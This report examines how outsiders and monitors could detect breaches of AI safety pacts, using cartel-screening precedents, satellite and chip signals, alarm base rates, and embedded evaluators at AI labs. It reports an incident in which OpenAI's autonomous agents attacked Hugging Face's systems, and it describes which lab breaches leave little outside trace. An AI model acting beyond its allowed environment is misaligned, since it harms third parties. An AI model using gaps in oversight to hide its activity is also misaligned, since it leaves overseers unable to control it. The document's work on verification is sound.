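Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Dealers in several of the affected shares started quoting odd eighths on 27 May, and dealers in Apple did so on the next trading day. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft made the change together. The timing suggests collusion, because dealers with an innocent economic reason for avoiding odd eighths would have had little reason to stop when newspapers reported the practice.

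Investors sued, and the Justice Department opened an investigation. Its staff interviewed the professors and sat on trading desks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Launched Into Nasdaq Stock Trading*. The Department of Justice (1996) told the court that its staff later reviewed thousands of pages of documents from the dealers. A separate SEC investigation concluded that dealers had widely followed a pricing convention that natural economic forces did not explain.

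Something similar happened with LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks set by reporting their own borrowing costs. In 2008 The Wall Street Journal used a screen to report that banks might be artificially lowering the rate. In *Recent Successes of Screens for Conspiracies and Manipulations*, Abrantes-Metz (2014) writes that the LIBOR investigations began after these reports and her own research.

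Competition authorities have also found cartels by screening. Harrington (2021), in *Cartel screening is for companies law firms and economic consultancies*, lists cartels in South African cement, Korean subway construction and Brazilian petrol retailing. In a 2016 survey he cites, 15 of 27 competition authorities said they did some screening.

### What authorities use now

*Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), the newest survey, describes screens in several countries. It comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which is asking its government for better data. Spain's tool, BRAVA, is trained on a national database of public contracts that includes losing bids, and the Spanish authority reports that BRAVA classifies at least 90% of cases correctly. Brazil's Cérebro ("brain") also compares the wording of bid documents and the hidden data in their files. It contributed to proceedings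 that Brazil opened in 2025 against 16 companies and 15 individuals over engineering tenders worth an estimated $2.2 billion.

The CMA has tried out its own screening tool with three government departments and says the trials have begun to produce leads. It can't yet screen the whole public sector because nobody in Britain collects losing bids centrally. An earlier British tool, which the CMA withdrew in 2020, failed partly because bid data wasn't pooled. Each public buyer ran it on its own tenders, so nobody could see patterns across buyers. Germany and Ireland are preparing laws that would give their authorities access to procurement data.

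There is no complete count of the cases that screens have opened, but the known numbers are small compared with those for leniency. Korea has screened public tenders since 2006, with a system that now draws on 1,042 purchasing bodies. According to the CMA, the system has helped to identify ten cases in the past eight years. The OECD counts more, 13 from 2018 to 2021, perhaps because the two counts use different standards for how much the system must have helped. By these counts, the system contributes to roughly one to three cases a year, whereas leniency has accounted for about half of the cartels Korea detects.

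In its accounts of its screening, the Swiss authority names only one investigation that a screen triggered. It still usually depends on whistleblowers, complaints and leniency. Three to five of its economists work on screens alongside other duties.

The comparison somewhat understates the value of screens. Many are new, and authorities also use them to check complaints that would otherwise be too weak to act on. Some leniency applications may also come from firms that fear detection by a screen. But screening still only supplements other ways of opening cases.

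### A pattern is not an agreement

Companies object that a screen can show only what firms did, not whether they agreed to do it, which is the offence. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, warns authorities against automatically equating parallel prices with wrongdoing. Two petrol stations on the same road can watch each other's signs and keep their prices high without speaking, which is legal in most countries.

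A suspicious pattern can also have an innocent explanation that isn't obvious. After Christie and Schultz published their findings, *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argued that the pattern came from preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer whether or not that dealer quotes the best price. A dealer sure of its orders gains little by narrowing its quotes. Statistics alone could not easily have settled the dispute, so the investigators' access to documents mattered.

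This objection rules out convicting on a screen alone, which few people defend. In *Detecting Cartels* (2008), Harrington found it hard to imagine economic analysis by itself discovering and prosecuting a cartel, but thought it could identify industries worth a closer look. The Swiss authority's stated aim in screening is to establish reasonable grounds for suspicion, according to Karagök and Müller's *Screening for bid rigging in road construction* (2024). The proof in the road construction case came from searching the firms' premises.

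A competition authority needs grounds to raid a company, and a court may review them. In January 2024 the European Commission raided Michelin and other tyre makers. It had used AI to search hundreds of thousands of public statements and earnings calls for hints about future prices, and its staff had then assessed what the software flagged. Michelin challenged the raid. McCann FitzGerald's *Levelling the playing field?* reports that the EU's General Court accepted this combination of software and human review for the main period under suspicion. The court annulled the inspection decision for an earlier period because the screening had not produced sufficiently serious evidence.

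### What a screen needs

Screens have worked where there were many comparable observations. The Swiss study used hundreds of tenders for similar road work and left out tunnels because only a handful of specialised firms build them. A single odd tender is weak evidence, and a firm that seldom bids can escape notice, as one member of the Swiss cartel did.

They also had a benchmark of innocent behaviour, such as prices after a cartel collapsed or prices in another city. Without one, low variation could mean either collusion or a stable market. The benchmark also has to resemble the suspected market, or differences in costs and customers will look like collusion.

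Screens also need past cases to be tested on. The Swiss authority considers industries it has never investigated less suitable for screening, because it would not know which patterns indicate collusion there. It admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular, since it must catch cartels before it can learn to find them. Nobody has been caught secretly breaking an AI safety pact, so a screen for that offence would start with no examples.

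Finally, a screen needs data that suspects cannot easily withhold or doctor. The Swiss screen used official records of the opened bids, which the authority could obtain without alerting the firms. A bidder can lie about its costs or meetings, but it must submit a price to have any chance of winning the contract.

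## What can outsiders see of a lab's work, and what have they caught?

AI labs submit no bids, so outsiders have to screen them using public information about their buildings, chip orders, models, safety documents, job adverts and accounts. Some of these signals are quite accurate, but they mostly measure how much a lab could do or what it says it does, while a safety pact restricts what it actually does.

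### Buildings and power

Labs train and run their models in warehouses full of specialised chips. The largest warehouses use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company announcements.

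Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff identify AI data centres and estimate how many chips they hold. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary warehouse: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Staff count the cooling units and use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so this gives a rough figure for the power the computers can draw. Dividing that figure by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips.

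Suppose a site's cooling equipment implies that its computers draw 100 megawatts. If each chip draws one kilowatt and other equipment adds 74%, the allowance Epoch AI uses for some servers, the site holds about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the site probably holds between 41,000 and 80,000 chips.

The method can be much more accurate than that. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the estimate from seven cooling towers was 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. But misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another.

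Coverage is a bigger limitation. When Epoch AI launched the database, it covered 13 of the largest American sites. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could plausibly be from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss, and together they could hold a lot of chips. Few other public sources can be compared with the database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but sells its results.

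Free satellite images show cleared land long before any computer is running, so a rival may know about a new site a year ahead. It is harder to know what the construction means. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, for example. A pause like this might mean that a lab is keeping a promise to slow down, or that the builder is short of parts. Outsiders often don't know which lab will use a finished site, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for any one building is often secret.

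Other facilities can also look like data centres in electricity records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that aluminium smelters and desalination plants need about as much power as a very large data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that smaller data centres draw power much like hospitals, hotels and cold stores. It recommends using power records together with images, because each can reveal sites that the other misses.

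### Chip purchases

Chips are more closely tied than buildings to what a pact would limit, and few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore expect tracking chips through the supply chain to work better than searching for secret data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests requiring the leading chipmakers to hand over production and sales records, which inspectors could compare with the computing power that labs declare.

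The public sees much less than that. It has purchase announcements and estimates of who owns which chips. A satellite-imagery specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considered the announcements useful for following the growth of data centres. Epoch AI assumes that chips come into use about three months after their sale, so a lab's orders give some warning of what it will be able to do.

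A large chip order is weak evidence of a breach, though. A lab buys more chips when it gains customers, when its old ones wear out, or when it fears a shortage. A cloud provider may buy for several labs at once.

### Model releases and test scores

When a lab releases a model, outsiders can test it and compare its scores with those of earlier models. The results are the most direct public evidence of what a lab has achieved, but they arrive weeks or months after training ends, and the lab may have been using the model all that time. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic appears to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5.

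Labs never release some of their models. One of the models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never meant to release. The public knows about it only because of the hack. Labs may keep more models internal in the future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with researchers about what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought a lab might keep its best model and sell cheaper ones trained from it.

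Unreleased models make every public signal harder to interpret. If a lab releases nothing for six months, it may be pausing or keeping its best work for its own researchers. If its next model is far better than expected, the lab may have broken a pause, or it may have finished training before the pause began and waited to release the model.

Scher and Thiergart count progress in algorithms among the main difficulties in verifying an AI agreement, because labs keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, and a pact limits every training run to 100 units. A lab that obeys the limit next year can build a model that would have taken 300 units this year. A rival relying on this year's figures would accuse it of cheating. The same progress could let a lab break a limit on ability with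 too little computing for anyone to notice.

### Documents, jobs and accounts

Labs publish two main kinds of safety document. A framework sets out in advance what dangers the lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A model card, also called a system card, reports the tests on a particular model. Both are easy to obtain and compare, but they are the lab's own account of its work. A model card should appear on the day of release but sometimes comes months later, possibly just because the safety team was busy.

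Outsiders can also see when a lab rewrites its promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic received the institute's best overall grade, a C+. A lab that loosens a promise in public has not defected, but its rivals may reasonably doubt that it will keep its other promises.

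Job adverts can reveal a lab's plans months before the work starts. If a lab that had promised to pause advertised for people to manage large training runs, its rivals would want to know why. But the lab could well be replacing staff who had left or preparing for the end of the pause, and some companies leave old adverts up for months.

Company accounts are published later and contain less detail. Listed American companies report to investors every quarter, generally about six weeks after it ends. These reports must be truthful, so their figures carry more weight than a blog post. But Google's parent company reports on its search and advertising businesses as well as its AI work, and OpenAI, still unlisted, doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts. A breach that lasted 11 days would take up about an eighth of a quarter, and its cost would be hidden in a much larger total. Spending may also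 jump because a lab paid for next year's chips early.

### What would a breach look like from outside?

The table lists five commitments that labs have made or might make, and what evidence a breach of each would leave for someone with no access to the lab.

| Commitment | Trace of a breach | When outsiders could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No document, or one with parts missing | On the due date | Slow drafting; a dispute over what counts |
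| Give outside evaluators access | A model card that names no evaluator; a complaint from one | At release or months later | Confidentiality; evaluators too busy |
| Limit the computing used for training | More chips and data centres than the lab's known work seems to need | Often before the breach, but only as spare capacity | More customers |
| Pause a training run | A new model sooner than expected | Months later | Training finished before the pause |
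| Wait before using a new model for internal research | Almost none; perhaps unusually fast progress | Months later, if ever | Better ideas or more staff |

An evaluator knows if a lab has refused it access, but may keep quiet because it has signed a confidentiality agreement or doesn't want to offend a lab whose next model it hopes to test. The quality of access is even harder to judge, because a lab could truthfully describe either two days or two months of testing as external evaluation.

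A limit on training compute is hard to check from outside. Suppose a pact limits each training run to 3 million chip-days, the work of 100,000 chips for 30 days. A lab with a million chips has 30 million chip-days available in a month, so a run at twice the limit would use 6 million, or 20% of them. An outsider whose estimate of the lab's chips could easily be wrong by 40% can't detect a difference that small. Even an exact count wouldn't show whether the lab had broken the limit, because it could be using the same chips to serve customers.

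Scher and Thiergart describe a way round this that requires the lab's cooperation. The lab keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a monitor verifies the entries. If the monitor can account for 28 million of the 30 million chip-days, the remaining 2 million are too few for a forbidden run. The checks have to cover a long enough period, since a lab could spread a run across several months.

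A lab that pauses training still serves customers, so its data centres keep running and may look much the same in satellite images. More promisingly, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect large training runs in which the chips work in step, and that hiding such a run is expensive. A monitor would first need the right to install the meter.

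Waiting periods are the hardest commitment to check, because a model's release date doesn't show when it finished training and the wait began. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that labs report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and oversight of the models they use internally, in public documents or private reports to regulators. A lab that broke its waiting period would then have to put a false statement on record, although someone would still need access to show it was false.

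Outsiders can easily check whether a lab has met a duty to publish. They can partly see large building projects, but they can see almost nothing of a lab's internal use of AI. Labs can also hide some activity, so finding no trace of a breach is weak evidence of compliance. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six main layers of verification. AI Frontiers proposes putting human inspectors inside labs, with access to work logs and company messages, to enforce limits on automated research. It considers this feasible with today's technology and would use satellite and electricity data only as an extra precaution.

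Outsiders' record so far fits this pattern. Nearly all the breaches they have found or alleged concern published documents. No outsider is publicly known to have caught a lab exceeding a limit on training compute, breaking a pause or cutting short a waiting period. But labs have made few promises of those kinds, and breaches may have gone unnoticed, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how well labs would keep such promises.

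### Missed deadlines for safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Among other things, they promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, announced that most of the signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least part of the commitment. It relied only on what the companies had and hadn't published.

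xAI had released a draft and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. The Midas Project noticed when that date passed too, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described.

Companies eventually began publishing the missing documents. By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the commitments, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 published policies, including xAI's. So at least eight signatories still had no policy on the list, ten months after the original deadline. xAI now states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed model card for each of its frontier models. None of the signatories faced a formal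 penalty, because the commitments were voluntary. Publicity may have hurried some of them, but new laws and ordinary drafting delays could equally explain the timing.

### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental". On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that this omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

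Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion Google had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed report would come later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, reports in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the card did not mention outside testers until 28 April, when Google added that there had been some but did not name them. PauseAI dates the longer report to late June.

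On 29 August, in an open letter that PauseAI published, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a Seoul commitment to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing a model's risks. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that testers including the UK government's AI Security Institute had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

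That reply named a tester about five months after the release. PauseAI's case looks strong on the duty to explain, since reporters had asked Google about the institute in April and got no answer. It is much weaker on whether Google skipped any testing, because no outsider could see the tests. Google says it tested the model internally before release, and nobody has shown otherwise.

The dispute was also about what counts as a release. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). A pact with that definition would leave less room for an "experimental" exception. Definitions also mattered when OpenAI decided in 2025 not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

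### The first allegation under SB 53

In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before.

The Midas Project used OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards for models with that rating, to prevent conduct such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

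Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the same documents and disagreed.

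The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Public test scores helped outsiders challenge the company's private judgement, but they couldn't settle the matter because OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the allegation appears to be public as of early December 2026. The duty is easy to check, and a small watchdog found a possible mismatch between two published documents within a week. But deciding whether the mismatch was a breach takes someone who can question the company's staff and see its internal tests.

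### The intrusion that Hugging Face noticed first

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The incident is the clearest case of outsiders noticing a lab's internal activity before the lab did.

Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its security software uses AI models to separate real warnings from daily noise, and several related signals revealed the break-in. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They worked out that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it or who was running it.

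According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes how OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and published its account three days before the alert. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach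 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Within weeks, Iowa and several other states criticised OpenAI in a letter of 4 August for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that later that month Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

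If a monitor had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models were behind the attack, OpenAI would probably have sincerely denied it. Hugging Face had the evidence of the break-in, but OpenAI had the evidence of who was responsible and had not yet found it.

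## How often would a screen of AI labs be wrong, and what should follow an alarm?

A monitor that screened the labs from outside, using signals such as chip orders and model releases, would sometimes flag a lab that had kept all its promises. How much the monitor should trust an alarm depends on the screen's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of screened cases that are breaches.

### Most alarms would be false

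Suppose a pact has six members and its monitor screens each of them monthly, which gives 72 lab-months a year. A lab is breaking the pact in one of those lab-months. The screen catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of lab-months without a breach. On average, it raises 0.8 true alarms and 7.1 false ones a year, so only about one alarm in ten is real.

Innocent months outnumber guilty ones by 71 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. Catching more breaches would hardly help, because a screen that caught every breach would still be wrong in seven alarms out of eight if its false-alarm rate stayed the same. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If a stricter screen caught only half of all breaches but flagged just 1% of innocent months, about 41% of its alarms would be real.

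The monitor can also send inspectors into each flagged lab. Suppose they confirm 90% of real breaches and wrongly report a breach in 2% of innocent cases. They would then report 0.72 real breaches and 0.14 false ones a year, so about 84% of the breaches they report would be real.

| What the monitor requires before it punishes a lab | Breaches punished | Innocent cases punished per year | Share of punishments that are deserved |
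|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm | 80% | 7.1 | 10% |
| An inspection of every lab every month, with no screen | 90% | 1.4 | 39% |
| An alarm, then an inspection | 72% | 0.14 | 84% |
| An alarm, then inspections by two separate teams | 65% | 0.003 | Over 99% |

Inspectors who checked every lab every month would also face the base-rate problem and punish more innocent labs than guilty ones. The screen is useful mainly because it cuts inspections from 72 a year to about eight, and most of those will be of innocent labs.

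The number of labs and the monthly schedule are choices, but the other five figures are guesses. The nearest evidence for the 80% detection rate and the 10% false-alarm rate comes from Swiss road building, where Huber and Imhof's algorithms caught 83% of rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 15% of honest ones. To match the guesses, a screen of AI labs would have to do slightly better than that, with no known breaches to learn from. It would do far worse on some promises. A shortened waiting period, for example, leaves almost no trace outside the lab, so the screen might flag guilty labs no more often than innocent ones. The chance of a breach after an alarm would then still be 1 in 72.

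Nobody knows how often breaches happen either. If one happened only once in five years, about 2% of alarms would be real, and an inspector's finding of a breach would be no more likely to be right than wrong. If one lab cheated for six months of the year, 42% of alarms would be real.

The 84% also depends on the screen and the inspectors making their mistakes independently, but the same innocent fact could mislead both. Suppose a lab discovers a much better training method. Its next model is surprisingly good, so the screen flags the lab. Inspectors then meet engineers who don't want to describe their project, and take the secrecy for guilt. If inspectors wrongly confirmed 20% of the innocent labs that the screen had flagged, only about a third of their findings would be correct. An inspection should therefore draw on evidence that the screen didn't use. The six layers of verification that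 Baker and colleagues propose are largely independent for a similar reason, since the same fact is unlikely to mislead both a power sensor and an interview with an engineer.

### How cartels look for cheats

Cartels also have to tell cheating from chance, usually without inspectors. *A Theory of Oligopoly*, by the economist George Stigler (1964), treats policing a cartel as a problem of information. A member that secretly cuts its price will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate. Buyers may mention the lower price, but they also invent offers to get a better deal. Members of some cartels inspected one another's accounts, which Stigler thought gave only limited assurance. The basic evidence of cheating is that a member wins business it would not otherwise get.

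Customers also change suppliers for innocent reasons. In one of Stigler's illustrations, a firm suspects a rival when the firm has lost unusually many customers and the rival has gained unusually many of them. Chance alone would produce that combination about 10% of the time, the same false-alarm rate as in the lab example.

Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, use dice to explain why cheating is hard to detect. Six sellers charge the same price, and each of 60 buyers rolls a die every week to choose one. Each seller expects ten sales a week but will often make fewer than eight. If one seller cheats and takes one sale a week from each of the others, an honest seller's average falls from ten to nine, while its weekly sales have a standard deviation of about 2.9. It would need about 33 weeks of figures before that drop reached two standard errors,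 which bad luck alone would produce about one time in 40. AI labs release major models only a few times a year, so a rival watching for suspiciously good ones could wait years for as much evidence.

Stigler expected cartels to work best where buyers reveal prices fully and correctly, as governments do when they open sealed bids in public, because nobody can then cut a price in secret. A pact's drafters could likewise base its rules on facts recorded by someone other than the lab, such as a chip supplier's deliveries or power meter readings.

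### Price wars that nobody caused

A cartel that can't identify the cheat may have to punish everyone. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has produced too much, or only that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger price, all the members compete normally for a fixed time and then resume colluding.

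In Green and Porter's model no firm ever cheats. Every member can work out that the others have no reason to, so each knows that a low price reflects weak demand. They still have to punish a low price with a price war, because if they ignored it, each firm could produce a little extra without risk, and all of them would start doing so.

Green and Porter give an example using roughly the values Porter had estimated for American rail freight in the 1880s. In each week of collusion, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger, which sets off a ten-week price war. The industry therefore has about one price war a year. These wars hold the cartel together, though outsiders might take them for signs that it is falling apart.

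A safety pact run like this would do much worse, because its alarms would be more frequent. If six innocent labs each had a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm in a given month, the chance of a month without an alarm would be 0.9^6, or 53%. If the pact ended at the first alarm, it would last about two months on average and have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of surviving a year. If each alarm instead suspended the pact for a month, it would be in force about two-thirds of the time.

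Suspending a pact also does more harm in AI than in rail freight. A cartel can raise its prices again after a price war, but labs that raced for a month would keep whatever they had built.

But a pact can't ignore its alarms, because then labs could break it without consequence. It can avoid the cartel's dilemma by getting better information. The firms in Green and Porter's model can't single out a suspect, whereas a screen of labs flags a particular lab and inspectors can find out what it did. If the pact ended only after an inspection had confirmed a breach, the chance of a needless collapse would still be about 13% a year, which is too high for a pact meant to last a decade.

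### Question, inspect, then punish

A graduated response would match the burden of each step to the strength of the evidence. After an alarm, the monitor would privately ask the lab for an explanation within a few days and tell it to preserve its records. An honest lab could often settle the matter by showing a purchase order, while a guilty one would have to confess or risk penalties for lying in writing. A denial wouldn't prove that the lab had complied, though, since a lab may not know what its own systems have done, as OpenAI did not for several days after the attack on Hugging Face.

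If the answer didn't settle the question, inspectors would visit the lab. Meanwhile, the rival labs would keep to the pact and the suspected lab would freeze the suspect job. If every alarm led to a week's freeze, each lab would lose a little over a week a year to false alarms. That loss is noticeable, and a good reason to settle as many cases as possible by letter. Refusing an inspection should itself count as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation rules work similarly, and that a refusal may also suggest the party is hiding a real violation.

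A sanction would come last and fall only on the lab at fault. About one confirmed finding in six would still be wrong, which is far too many if the penalty runs to billions of dollars. A second team could check the evidence first, so that innocent labs would almost never be punished. This would cut the share of breaches punished from 72% to 65%, so the penalty needed to deter a $2 billion gain would rise from about $2.8 billion to $3.1 billion, a small increase for that protection. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no one party can misuse the system.

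The drawback is that a breach of the 14-day waiting period could be over before anyone opened the lab's logs, so the monitor would need the power to punish past breaches as well as stop ongoing ones. It should also keep unconfirmed alarms secret from the other members. Rivals that heard about eight alarms a year would either stop believing them or start preparing to race.

### Evaluators inside the labs

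All of this depends on inspectors who can find out what happened. The most advanced arrangement so far is the embedded evaluator, which Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting in September 2026. He wants these evaluators to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. He cites banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The update also states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

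METR relied on such access for its first large product. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute and the company's use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

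Someone checking a limit on training or a waiting period would want much the same data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations. Inspectors' rate of false findings might therefore be far higher than 2% when a rule depends on judgement, such as whether a model is "similar" to a dangerous one. They should do better on a question of fact, such as when engineers first used a new model.

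Access also lets evaluators compare what a lab knows with what it tells the public, which satellite images cannot do. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

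OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

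For a safety pact, the limit on scope matters more than the number of evaluators, because nobody can rule out an undeclared training run without the records for all the lab's chips.

### How independent are they?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job. He rejects the comparison with bank regulation because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

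The last objection is the most serious for a pact, because an evaluator who expects to lose access after a damaging finding has a reason to be gentle, and a lab that decided to defect could first end the arrangement. METR's conduct is more encouraging. It took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, apart from free use of the company's models. In May, METR (2026) published a review which found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A pact could address the risk of dismissal by requiring every member to keep its evaluators for a fixed term and treating early dismissal as a breach. Amodei now wants to go further and require embedded evaluators by law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

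The auditors that the Accord's signatories are to hire by 31 December 2026 could be the assessors that some of them already use. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its Accord commitments. If each of the six companies hires its own auditor, the auditors may apply different standards, and a rival couldn't tell whether a lab got a clean report because it complied or because its auditor was lenient.

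A government inspectorate would be harder to dismiss. A proposal in AI Frontiers would have American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading labs. They could question employees, look first at the jobs that use the most computing, and use AI to search the company's files. The proposal relies on the extensive logs that labs already keep. It would also give a rival state's inspectors a close view of a lab's methods. Its answer is that determined states can already steal much of this, which is unlikely to reassure a lab's security staff. Even a friendly evaluator adds some risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

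### What may an evaluator reveal?

Anthropic can't veto the conclusions METR publishes about it, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But the company can remove confidential information, and in the October assessment it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the removed evidence.

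A committee of British MPs asked about these redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She declined to supply the missing material because it could speed up other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

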